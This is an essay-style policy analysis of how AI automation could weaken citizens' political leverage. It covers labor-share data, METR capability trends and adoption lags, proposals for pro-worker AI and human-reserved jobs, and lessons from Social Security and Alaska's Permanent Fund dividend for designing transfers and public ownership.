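Income tax offers a partial test of whether people lose political leverage when they pay a smaller share of taxes. According to Internal Revenue Service data, the top 1% of American taxpayers paid about 40% of federal income tax in 2022, up from about 19% in 1980, and the bottom half paid about 3% in 2022. Poorer Americans kept their votes over that period, and Medicaid grew from about 20 million members to more than 70 million, which suggests that a say in politics does not depend on paying income tax.

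This is good evidence that a democracy doesn't abandon people just because they pay little income tax, but it is weaker evidence about people whose work nobody needs. Most of the bottom half work or used to work, and they pay payroll and sales taxes. The top 1% also earn their money from hospitals, law firms and factories that would close without lower-paid staff.

Until 1918, British men who received poor relief could lose the right to vote. A government would find it harder to take the vote from a majority living on a basic income, but it could start with a smaller group.

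### Rising pay and a shrinking share

Workers' share of national income can fall while their pay rises. Average pay per hour is the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 an hour and workers get 60%, they earn $60. If automation then raises output to $130 and cuts their share to 50%, they earn $65.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that average wages normally rise when labor's share of income falls. They estimate that a lower labor share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect average wages to fall if the share drops because companies use market power to extract rent.

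The general point is sound, but the estimates deserve little weight because the result about wages depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's formula, output per hour is A × k^(1 − λ), where A is productivity, k is capital per hour worked and λ is the labor share. They hold A constant when λ changes. If k is $200, cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.5 raises output by 70%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the same cut lowers output by 15%.

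Current US data show real hourly pay rising while labor's share of output falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts real hourly pay in the third quarter 0.7% above a year earlier. It puts labor's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

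*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the labor share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. These figures qualify Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the share has stayed around 60% for a century. But AI can't have caused most of the decline, which happened years before ChatGPT.

Workers can lose leverage even as their pay rises. In the example above, workers gain $5 an hour, but owners' income rises from $40 to $65. A government that can tax the owners now depends less on wages for revenue.

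### How far the labor share could fall

Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, moving goods and keeping order, and "supplementary" if it can, which may include live performance and hospitality. AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary work, but not at rapidly rising wages.

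After that, nobody earns more than it would cost to run the computers that could replace them. If H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and Q is the computing power available,

labor share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H).

Labor's share of income is at most 50% when Q equals H and at most 5% when Q is 19 times H. The share approaches zero as Q keeps growing.

Restrepo argues that total wages still don't fall below their level before AI, because workers as a group could always go on producing as they did before and so wouldn't accept less. This guarantee weakens if they have to compete with AI companies for land and energy, and individual workers' wages can still fall. It also doesn't preserve people's leverage. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but in this future nobody would miss their work.

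The model's figures allow a crude estimate of timing, though the model itself doesn't give a date. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Matching the brains of 4 billion workers would therefore take 40,000 to 4 million times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, reaching that level would take about 15 to 22 years. AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so it could replace workers much sooner.

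### From capability to institutions

AI can change how a government treats its people only after a series of steps that each take time. It has to become capable enough, employers have to adopt it, and the effects have to reach jobs, tax receipts, policy and finally institutions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, in just under two years.

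Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that errors in human completion times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the doubling time. An error that large would move the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. A bigger doubt is whether each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

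AI is also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

AI may speed up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), sees this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

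AI performs much worse on ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with AI's performance on real tasks inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the real one at Google. If real performance improved as fast as METR's horizons, closing a gap that size would take about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay is probably longer. Most employers also adopt AI more slowly than AI companies do. American factories didn't get half their power from electricity until about four decades after the first power stations opened, partly because they had to be rebuilt around it.

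**Employment.** Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" so far, though it might be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month while unemployment fell to 4% (AP, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter with no increase in hours worked. Widespread automation could produce this pattern, but productivity growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, close to its long-run rate of 2.2%.

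Jobs can disappear slowly even after employers adopt AI, because many would rather stop hiring than dismiss people. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it still has 59% of its original staff after five years.

**Tax receipts, policy and institutions.** Employers withhold tax from each paycheck, so lost wages reduce revenue within months. US income and payroll tax receipts were still rising in fiscal 2026. Policy takes longer to change because it depends on budgets and elections, and there is no clear case of a government cutting services because AI made its people less necessary. Institutions usually change slowest. After their oil production peaked, countries took fifteen years to gain about 9 percentage points on a democracy index. An autocrat can change institutions much faster, as Kuwait's emir did.

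### A fast case and a slow case

The lags below are rough judgments, not forecasts. They are measured from the end of 2026, with each step starting when the previous one is well advanced. In reality the steps overlap, and a country could stop partway.

| Step | Evidence at the end of 2026 | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | Strong on checkable tasks, weaker on judgment | 2 years (2028) | 8 years (2034) |
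| Employers and ministries adopt it widely | Real work lags far behind tests | 2 years (2030) | 15 years (2049) |
| Paid work shrinks | Little displacement, some signs among the young | 1 year (2031) | 5 years (2054) |
| Wage taxes shrink as a share of revenue | No sign in US federal receipts | 1 year (2032) | 1 year (2055) |
| Governments cut services | No clear case due to AI | 2 years (2034) | 5 years (2060) |
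| Institutions weaken | No clear case due to AI | 4 years (2038) | 15 years (2075) |

The fast case takes 12 years and the slow case 49, and neither can safely be ruled out. The fast case requires METR's trend to continue and organizations to change much faster than they did with electricity. The slow case requires AI to stay weak at judgment for years, or employers to have trouble using it.

Citizens would lose leverage well before the last step. A strike loses its force once the employer could manage without the strikers, even if it hasn't yet replaced them. If a ministry kept all its clerks but had AI ready to take over if they walked out, the clerks would have no leverage, even though employment, wages and tax receipts still looked normal. In the fast case this could happen by about 2030, eight years before institutions visibly weakened. Drago's estimate that the outcome would be locked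 in within one to five years is plausible for this loss of bargaining power, but much less so for the collapse of an established democracy.

Office workers whose output is easy to check will probably lose leverage first. Young workers may lose jobs sooner, but most had little leverage to begin with. It would matter more politically if experienced government clerks lost leverage, because they can obstruct unlawful orders. Nurses, electricians and soldiers should keep their leverage longer, since replacing them takes robots as well as AI. Where elections are honest, voters will lose leverage last.

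### Warning signs and false alarms

No single statistic measures leverage, and every plausible warning sign can have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wages supply less of government revenue | The state could afford to lose workers' taxes | A stock-market boom or a payroll tax cut |
| Strikes by critical workers win less | Employers can manage without them | A recession, large stocks or a divided union |
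| Services for non-workers shrink while revenue grows | Refusing these people costs the government little | Rising defense costs, or a party keeping an old promise |
| Employers stop hiring beginners | AI does entry-level work | High interest rates, or too much hiring earlier |
| Fewer police can control a large protest | A handpicked force is enough | A small or poorly organized opposition |

A single figure can easily mislead, as November's job losses show. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the totals for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell, and economists found the report hard to reconcile with other indicators (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026). The labor share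 is also an ambiguous warning sign, because economists have blamed its long decline on globalization, weaker unions, dominant companies and an aging population as well as technology.

A sign that citizens are losing leverage is more convincing when the usual other explanations for it don't apply. If dockworkers lose a strike when unemployment is 4%, their union is united and importers have little stock on hand, it becomes more likely that they lost because machines could replace them. The evidence would be stronger still if wages were also supplying less of the government's revenue and people without jobs were losing services.

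Calm can mislead too, because a fall in the number of strikes, like an absence of protests, could mean either contentment or weakness.

### Why protections may have to come first

Suppose citizens can force the government to make concessions worth up to $12 billion a year, and AI begins reducing this by $1.5 billion every year. They want a protection that would cost the government $9 billion a year, which they can still win for two years. But the statistics take a year to show the decline, and passing the law takes two more. By then they can win at most $7.5 billion a year, so if they start campaigning only when the statistics show the decline, they will be a year too late.

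A public claim on future AI profits may also meet less resistance now than after powerful companies come to depend on them, because few people will fight hard to keep profits that don't exist yet.

But if a country acts early and AI progress then stalls, it could be stuck with expensive rules against a danger that never came. This risk favors protections that are worth having even if AI progresses slowly, such as better courts and honest election counts, and measures that take effect only when an indicator reaches an agreed level. Unemployment would be a poor indicator, because citizens can lose leverage while everyone still has a job.

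Protections won early also have to last, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could repeal laws it passed when it still needed them. Winning protections early therefore matters most when they leave citizens with something they can still withhold, since the threat of withholding it would discourage repeal.

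## Choosing ways to keep human work valuable

The main thing most working-age people can withhold is their work. A government could try to keep that work valuable by steering research and tax policy toward AI that helps workers, by spreading AI widely enough that ordinary people own and direct it, or by reserving some jobs for people by law. The first two approaches rely on augmentation, which means using AI to make a person's work more productive instead of replacing it.

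The main objection is that once AI alone does a job as well as a person with AI, the person adds nothing, and a company that keeps her loses business to rivals that don't. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their scenario, within a year, keeping people involved slows the system down and makes its results worse.

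### What a person adds to AI

An employer has a financial reason to keep a person only if

value of work by both − value of work by AI alone > cost of employing the person.

Suppose a claims adjuster using AI does work worth $160,000 a year to an insurer, and the AI alone would do $100,000 worth, so the adjuster adds $60,000. A better AI then does $190,000 worth alone and $200,000 worth with the adjuster. Her output with AI has risen by a quarter, but she now adds only $10,000. Rising productivity is therefore poor evidence that augmentation is preserving workers' leverage.

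In a 2024 review, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI in these experiments is years out of date, but the pattern fits the objection.

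People still add something to AI's work where success is hard to judge. A researcher who designs evaluations with AI, for example, should do better than AI alone, since METR's staff found none of the models' own designs useful. People once added something to chess programs too. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Today even the world champion would usually weaken a leading program by overruling it.

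Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, expect AI to be more useful for helping experts than for replacing them. They argue that a system working alone has to be nearly flawless, while one that advises an expert can help even if it makes mistakes. This explains well why people still have a role, but it also implies that the role will shrink as AI becomes more reliable. They think AI that exceeds all human abilities is far off, a view that is harder to defend now that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every 3.6 months. Their other argument, that societies should prepare for several possible futures, doesn't depend on that forecast.

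### Steering research and taxes toward workers

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They give three imaginary examples of AI tools for aircraft mechanics. A tool that let untrained people do repairs by following instructions would cut mechanics' pay, because airlines would no longer need trained staff. A tool that helped trained mechanics diagnose harder faults would make them more useful, but it would also let beginners compete with veterans. A tool that taught mechanics to service spacecraft would create work that hardly anyone does yet, so it would not take work from others.

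They conclude that only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940, which helps explain why earlier automation didn't make labor worthless. But the machines of that period couldn't learn the new tasks, whereas AI might learn them as quickly as people do.

Companies may automate too much even when people are still worth employing. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour because her employer depends on her, but could earn only $25 elsewhere. A machine can do the same work for $35 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but society spends $35 on a machine to free up labor worth $25. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms tend to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Automating those jobs is profitable partly because it removes the workers'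 leverage.

Taxes can give companies another reason to choose AI over workers. If a worker and an AI system each cost $50,000 before tax, a 30% tax on wages and a 5% tax on AI raise their costs to $65,000 and $52,500. The company would choose the AI even if the worker produced $12,000 more. Equal tax rates would remove this bias, but they wouldn't save the worker's job if the AI cost only $10,000. Equalizing the rates by cutting wage taxes would also make the government depend less on workers for revenue, while raising taxes on AI equipment would discourage investment, as robot and compute taxes would.

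Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. Public insurance programs paid for 43% of US health spending in 2023, or $2.1 trillion, and government provides 92% of school funding. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using this money to favor tools that support nurses and teachers. There is some precedent in a 2009 law that offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. A country that imports its AI has little influence over research, but it can still choose what its hospitals and schools buy.

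Critics doubt that governments can pick the right technologies. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can lower its price. Universal schooling lowered the price of reading and writing in the same way, yet it is not generally considered bad for workers. Gans also finds no clear link between the proposed policies and a specific market failure. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for policymakers to plan.

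Spreading a skill can be good for people overall, as Gans argues, but it can still reduce workers' leverage, because strikers are easier to replace when more people can do their jobs. Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to almost anyone with a car, and the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. The objection about prediction is stronger, because an AI assistant for custodians can give them helpful advice or monitor them constantly, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit they don't know which use employers will find more profitable. This uncertainty is a reason to remove tax biases and give workers a say in how employers use AI rather than subsidize particular products.

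In the model in *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), the benefits of steering first rise as technology makes labor less valuable, then fall beyond a critical threshold, after which the best policy shifts toward redistribution. An example shows why this could happen. A 10% raise gives someone who earns $20,000 another $2,000, which may matter more to them than the $5,000 from a 10% raise does to someone who earns $50,000. But if the lower earner's market wage falls to $1,000, a 10% raise is only $100, and a transfer would help far more.

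Korinek and Stiglitz measure welfare rather than leverage. Past the threshold, a government that followed their advice could leave people comfortable without restoring their power over it. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's summary of the research, presents steering as a way to gain time to build new institutions. Korinek and Lockwood likewise list it among the policies for preparing for an economy with little labor, rather than running one.

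### Spreading AI that people own and direct

Drago and Laine want individuals and small firms to control AI themselves. Their program has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize:

- Avert catastrophes by building defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new diseases in wastewater and rewriting insecure software. They fear that an AI disaster would lead governments to concentrate control of AI in a few hands.
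- Diffuse AI, at first through tools that people direct, and later through AI agents that each serve one person and earn that person an income.
- Democratize institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check a government that uses AI.

The defenses need to come first because spreading capable AI also spreads the ability to misuse it, and nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. If the defenses come too late, the spread of AI could cause the disaster that Drago and Laine think would end that spread.

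Drago has tried to put the idea into practice by co-founding Workshop Labs, a company that aims to build AI that keeps its users' data private. If a bookkeeper's knowledge of her clients stays under her control, an AI company can't use it to train her replacement. Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a similar goal. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) proposes to "build AI that extends human will and judgment" by letting people adapt models to their own needs. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes this as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest model than about having one they can make their own.

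A model that a business can customize doesn't necessarily help its employees. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms increasingly train AI on their own experts' work, after which the experts become expendable. They propose giving workers legal rights over this use of their expertise. Without those rights, an insurer could customize a model with its best adjusters' decisions and then dismiss the adjusters.

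Owning an AI agent also doesn't guarantee an income from it. Suppose a bookkeeper charges a client $30,000 a year and uses an agent that costs $2,000. If the client can run an equally good agent for $2,000, the bookkeeper can charge extra only for what she adds, such as judgment, trust or information the client doesn't have. If she adds nothing, competition pushes her fee down to $2,000, however faithfully the agent serves her. Drago and Laine accept that augmentation isn't a permanent fix. They hope people will use the time it gives them to acquire data, businesses and a share of the AI economy, but the income from those assets would come from ownership rather than work.

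### Reserving jobs for people by law

Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards, or serving as senior executives. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be human. Other laws reserve particular decisions for humans. Since 2025, California has let health insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary only when a doctor or another qualified health professional makes the decision.

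A rule like this removes the competitive pressure to drop the person, since no rival can legally do so either. But workers have less leverage when only a rule requires their work than when employers need it and can't replace it. If they strike, the government can end the disruption by suspending the rule. In 1951 Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own gas, which kept attendants employed. When the pandemic left gas stations short of staff in 2020, the state suspended the ban, and in 2023 it let stations throughout the state offer self-service.

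Suppose a doctors' strike would cost a government $6 billion because hospitals can't treat patients without them. Then AI becomes able to do their work, but the law still reserves it for doctors. If suspending the law would cost the government only $1 billion in lost votes and legal trouble, the most the doctors can win falls to $1 billion, and even that depends on voters and courts willing to defend the law. Needed work can give leverage to people without political power, as it did to coal miners who couldn't vote, but work that is only legally required can't, because people need political power to keep the requirement.

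Some jobs are worth reserving for humans because they carry the authority to refuse. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker preacher William Penn, even though the court locked the jurors up without food and then fined them. A higher court later ruled that judges couldn't punish jurors for their verdict. The jurors' power didn't depend on the economic value of their work. Human judges, election officials and police commanders can obstruct a government in the same way, as long as the government is unwilling to break or rewrite the law openly.

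A job reserved for humans can also become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals to pay claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Human decision-makers act as a check only if they have enough time, information and job security to say no.

Reserving whole professions for humans could be expensive. Patients would pay for doctors they didn't need, and some would get worse care if doctors overruled better AI. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules, so that nurse practitioners with AI could do some of the work now reserved for doctors. They report that licensing generally raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality. Patients might also consult an AI system abroad, but a defendant can't choose another country's court. The case for legal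 protection is therefore strongest for the few jobs that control punishment, elections and the use of force.

### How long augmentation could help

In April 2025 Drago and Laine expected people to keep an advantage on vague tasks that require a lot of context for at least a few years. They cited a projection that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80% of the time, and almost nine years away for year-long tasks. The projection assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every seven months. If it doubles every 3.6 months instead, AI would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2028 and year-long tasks around the end of 2029.

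In the fast case described earlier, AI can do most office work by 2028 and employers adopt it widely by 2030, so augmentation would protect office workers for only two to four years. In the slow case, augmentation could help them for eight years before AI can do most of their work, and some would stay useful for another decade or more while employers adapted. Nurses and electricians would have longer in both cases.

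The proposals differ in how soon they could help and in what remains of them afterward. The times below are rough judgments.

| Choice | Time before it helps | What remains once AI alone does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on workers and AI | 1–2 years after a law passes | Very little if AI is much cheaper |
| Research and public purchasing that favor augmentation | 3–10 years | Better services, but little demand for workers |
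| AI tools that individuals control | Months for existing tools | Whatever data, customers or assets people have acquired |
| Human judges, jurors and election officials | None where the law already requires them | The authority to refuse, if the law survives |

If human labor becomes unnecessary quickly, a new research program could easily come too late to help. A government worried about that case should start with taxes, workers' rights over their data and the legal protection of key offices.

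Even a short delay in the loss of leverage can matter. In the earlier example, the maximum that citizens could win started at $12 billion and fell by $1.5 billion a year, so after three years they were a year too late to get a protection costing $9 billion. If augmentation slowed the decline to $1 billion a year, the maximum after three years would be $9 billion, just enough to get the protection.

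## Designing transfers, dividends and ownership that give citizens power

If augmentation only delays the loss of work, people will eventually need an income that doesn't depend on a job. Tens of millions already live mainly on money from the government, and some of them have far more political power than others.

### Why pensioners are stronger than welfare recipients

In the 1950s, older Americans took less part in politics than younger ones. Social Security, the federal pension program created in 1935, still paid modest amounts and did not cover many of them. By the 1970s it covered nearly all of them and kept most out of poverty. Campbell argues in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that the program made them a political force by giving them the time and money to take part, a clear stake in what the government did, and a shared identity that parties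 and lobby groups could appeal to. When the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits in 1981, pensioners flooded Congress with letters and the proposals soon failed.

The lobby didn't win everything. In 1983 Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months and raised the retirement age. But the higher age applied only to people then about 45 or younger.

The pensioners who depended most on Social Security did the most to defend it. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of pensioners got over 80% of their income from the program, while the richest fifth got 18%. Political activity usually rises with income, but Campbell (2002) found in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to have written to an official about the program. The pattern was weaker for voting and donations. Living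 on government money therefore need not make people politically passive, though these pensioners had worked for decades.

Recipients of means-tested aid, which goes only to people with low incomes, have often had much less political power. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act*, citing the political scientist Joe Soss, explains that people learn what to expect from government through its programs. Soss found that American mothers on welfare learned from their caseworkers that complaining was useless or risky, and came to see the whole government the same way. In 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of this aid, and the number of recipients fell by more than half within five years.

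Several differences help explain why one group could defend itself and the other couldn't:

- **Numbers and votes.** Social Security had more than 40 million recipients in 1996, nearly all of them adults. Welfare had about 12 million, and two-thirds were children.
- **Universality.** Almost everyone hopes to grow old, while few people expect to need welfare.
- **A sense of having earned it.** Workers pay into Social Security. President Franklin Roosevelt said that because of these contributions, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".
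- **Organization.** Pensioners had AARP, a lobby with tens of millions of members. Welfare recipients had nothing comparable.

Contributing to Social Security gave American pensioners a political claim to their benefits. Congress can still change future benefits, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to them.

A basic income in a democracy would go to everyone, so its recipients would be numerous and able to vote. But they might no longer feel they had earned the money once a generation had grown up without work. Means-tested programs can also do well politically when enough people use them, as Medicaid did for decades before the 2025 cuts.

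Cash alone doesn't seem to make people politically active. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes an experiment in which nonprofits gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments had no effect on voting or political engagement. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports estimates that rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between richer and poorer people.

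Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend about a month before election day, and the money does seem to affect turnout there. James, Rivera and Smith (2022) found that a 10% ($182) increase in the dividend raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mainly among young, poor and minority voters. One likely reason for the difference, consistent with OpenResearch's explanation, is that Alaskans know the money comes from the state. But the evidence comes from a single state, where other things may have changed along with the dividend.

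### How Alaska's dividend lost its protection

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and certain other mineral revenue in a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend from the fund's earnings. Governor Jay Hammond hoped this would create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would protect the fund from politicians.

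Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend seemed to work for more than thirty years. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, even though the state would have paid dividends first. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports a poll of 1,004 voters for the Economic Security Project, a group that supports guaranteed income. In that poll, 84% agreed that residents, as the fund's owners, were entitled to equal shares of its earnings. BIEN's *US survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017) reports that a majority would have accepted a state income tax to keep the dividend. In 1984 most had preferred losing the dividend to paying an income tax.

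But after oil prices collapsed, Alaska Governor Bill Walker had already vetoed about half of the $1.362 billion that the legal formula required for the 2016 dividend, leaving each resident $1,022. The legislature didn't vote to override the veto, and one current and two former legislators sued.

In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the governor's veto of dividend money. The state can't spend the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal without amending the constitution. The fund's earnings have no such protection, so legislators must approve the dividend in each year's budget, and the governor can veto it. Since the ruling, legislators have usually cut the dividend to balance the budget, according to News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget*.

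Walker abandoned his campaign for reelection in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends, but the legislature wouldn't fund them. For 2026, Dunleavy proposed about $3,650 per person in a budget with a $1.5 billion deficit. The legislature settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, and added $144 million for schools (Sabbatini, *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*). Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the payment (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

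The fund itself is financially strong. *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (Alaska News, 2026) puts it at $91.9 billion, or about $150,000 for each recipient. Its yearly payment to the state now supplies about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, but only about a fifth of that payment reaches residents as dividends.

The dividend is popular, but support falls when keeping it means cutting services or raising taxes. In a poll published by Alaska Landmine (2021), voters split 48% to 48% on guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution if this meant deeper cuts to services, and opposed the guarantee by 53% to 42% if it meant a new sales or income tax. AARP found that more of its Alaska members supported than opposed capping the dividend to maintain services. Legislators facing a deficit must therefore choose among unpopular options, and cutting the dividend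 is the easiest because they only have to put a smaller number in the budget.

Alaska is therefore evidence that popularity and universality aren't enough to protect a payment, though it doesn't show that such payments are worthless. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, even during severe budget crises, and politicians haven't touched the protected principal.

### Who can take the income away

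Two schemes that pay people the same amount can leave them with very different amounts of power. The main schemes differ in who could stop the payments and what recipients could do in response.

| Design | Who can stop the income | What people can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Cash benefit | A legislative majority or a ruler | Votes |
| Public fund that pays a dividend | Whoever controls the budget or the fund | Votes |
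| Shares in people's own names | A company that stops paying dividends, or a government that courts can't restrain | Votes, shareholder votes and any money they can move |
| Rights to computing power | Whoever can override or bypass them | Votes and computing power |

A public fund is harder to spend than a yearly budget, especially if a constitution protects its principal. But the government usually controls the fund's shareholder votes, so the fund can increase politicians' power over companies without giving citizens any more control over the government. Norway's fund works well because Norwegians can vote out the government that runs it.

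Putting assets in people's own names makes them harder for a government to take back. From 2005 Britain gave children born since September 2002 at least £250 each in a Child Trust Fund, which they could withdraw at 18. In 2011 a new government ended the payments for newborns to save money, but children who already had accounts kept them. But many never claimed their accounts as young adults, and those who don't know they have one can't defend it.

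In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. They worry that a government could share out the wealth from AI and later stop. The key would give citizens something new to withhold, and the paper compares this to workers' power to withhold their labor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested something similar in 2024, when he imagined everyone owning a share of a future model's computing power that they could use, sell or donate.

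Computing rights come closest of these designs to replacing the leverage of a strike. In the hypothetical country described earlier, automation cut the cost of enduring a general strike to $3 billion. If people with keys could shut down enough computing to cost the government $15 billion, they might recover most of the leverage they had lost. But if the government could override the keys for $4 billion, they could win at most $4 billion. The keys would have to be very hard to override, but the companies that design the chips would probably know how.

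New chips could also make the keys irrelevant. Suppose the keys cover 30% of a country's computing power, which doubles every year. If the new chips come without keys, the covered share falls below 4% in three years. To prevent this, the right would have to apply to a share of all future computing, and somebody would have to enforce it against companies that wanted to build without keys.

People would also have to coordinate. One person's refusal to lease out a small amount of computing power would harm nobody, just as one worker staying home rarely closes a factory. Anyone who needed the rent to live on would find it hard to hold out, particularly after signing a long lease. Short leases and some savings would make a computing strike more credible. Hendrycks and his co-authors only sketch the idea, so there may be solutions they don't discuss.

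### How much the public would have to own

The yearly payment from a public stake is

payment per person = stake × company value × share paid out each year ÷ population.

A 10% stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion is worth $175 billion. A fund that owned this stake and paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute $7 billion a year, or about $20 for each of 340 million people.

Paying 340 million Americans $10,000 each would cost $3.4 trillion a year. At an annual payout of 4%, that would require about $85 trillion of assets, nearly half the net worth of American households in 2025. Holding that much would mean owning all of about 49 companies worth $1.75 trillion each, or 10% of about 490 such companies.

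A public stake in AI companies therefore can't fund a basic income today, but it is more useful as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that if AI stalls, the shares will earn little but people will still have wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares will probably be worth far more just as revenue from wage taxes falls. If the company in the example became 100 times as valuable, the same 10% stake would pay about $2,000 a person.

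If the government buys the shares at the market price, it pays for the growth investors already expect, and gains from AI only if AI does better than they expect. It could instead ask for shares in return for something companies need. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for roughly $9 billion in grants, most of which it had already promised. A government could also collect a tax in shares, as Altman proposed in 2021. Under his plan, large companies would give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a national fund, which would pay every adult.

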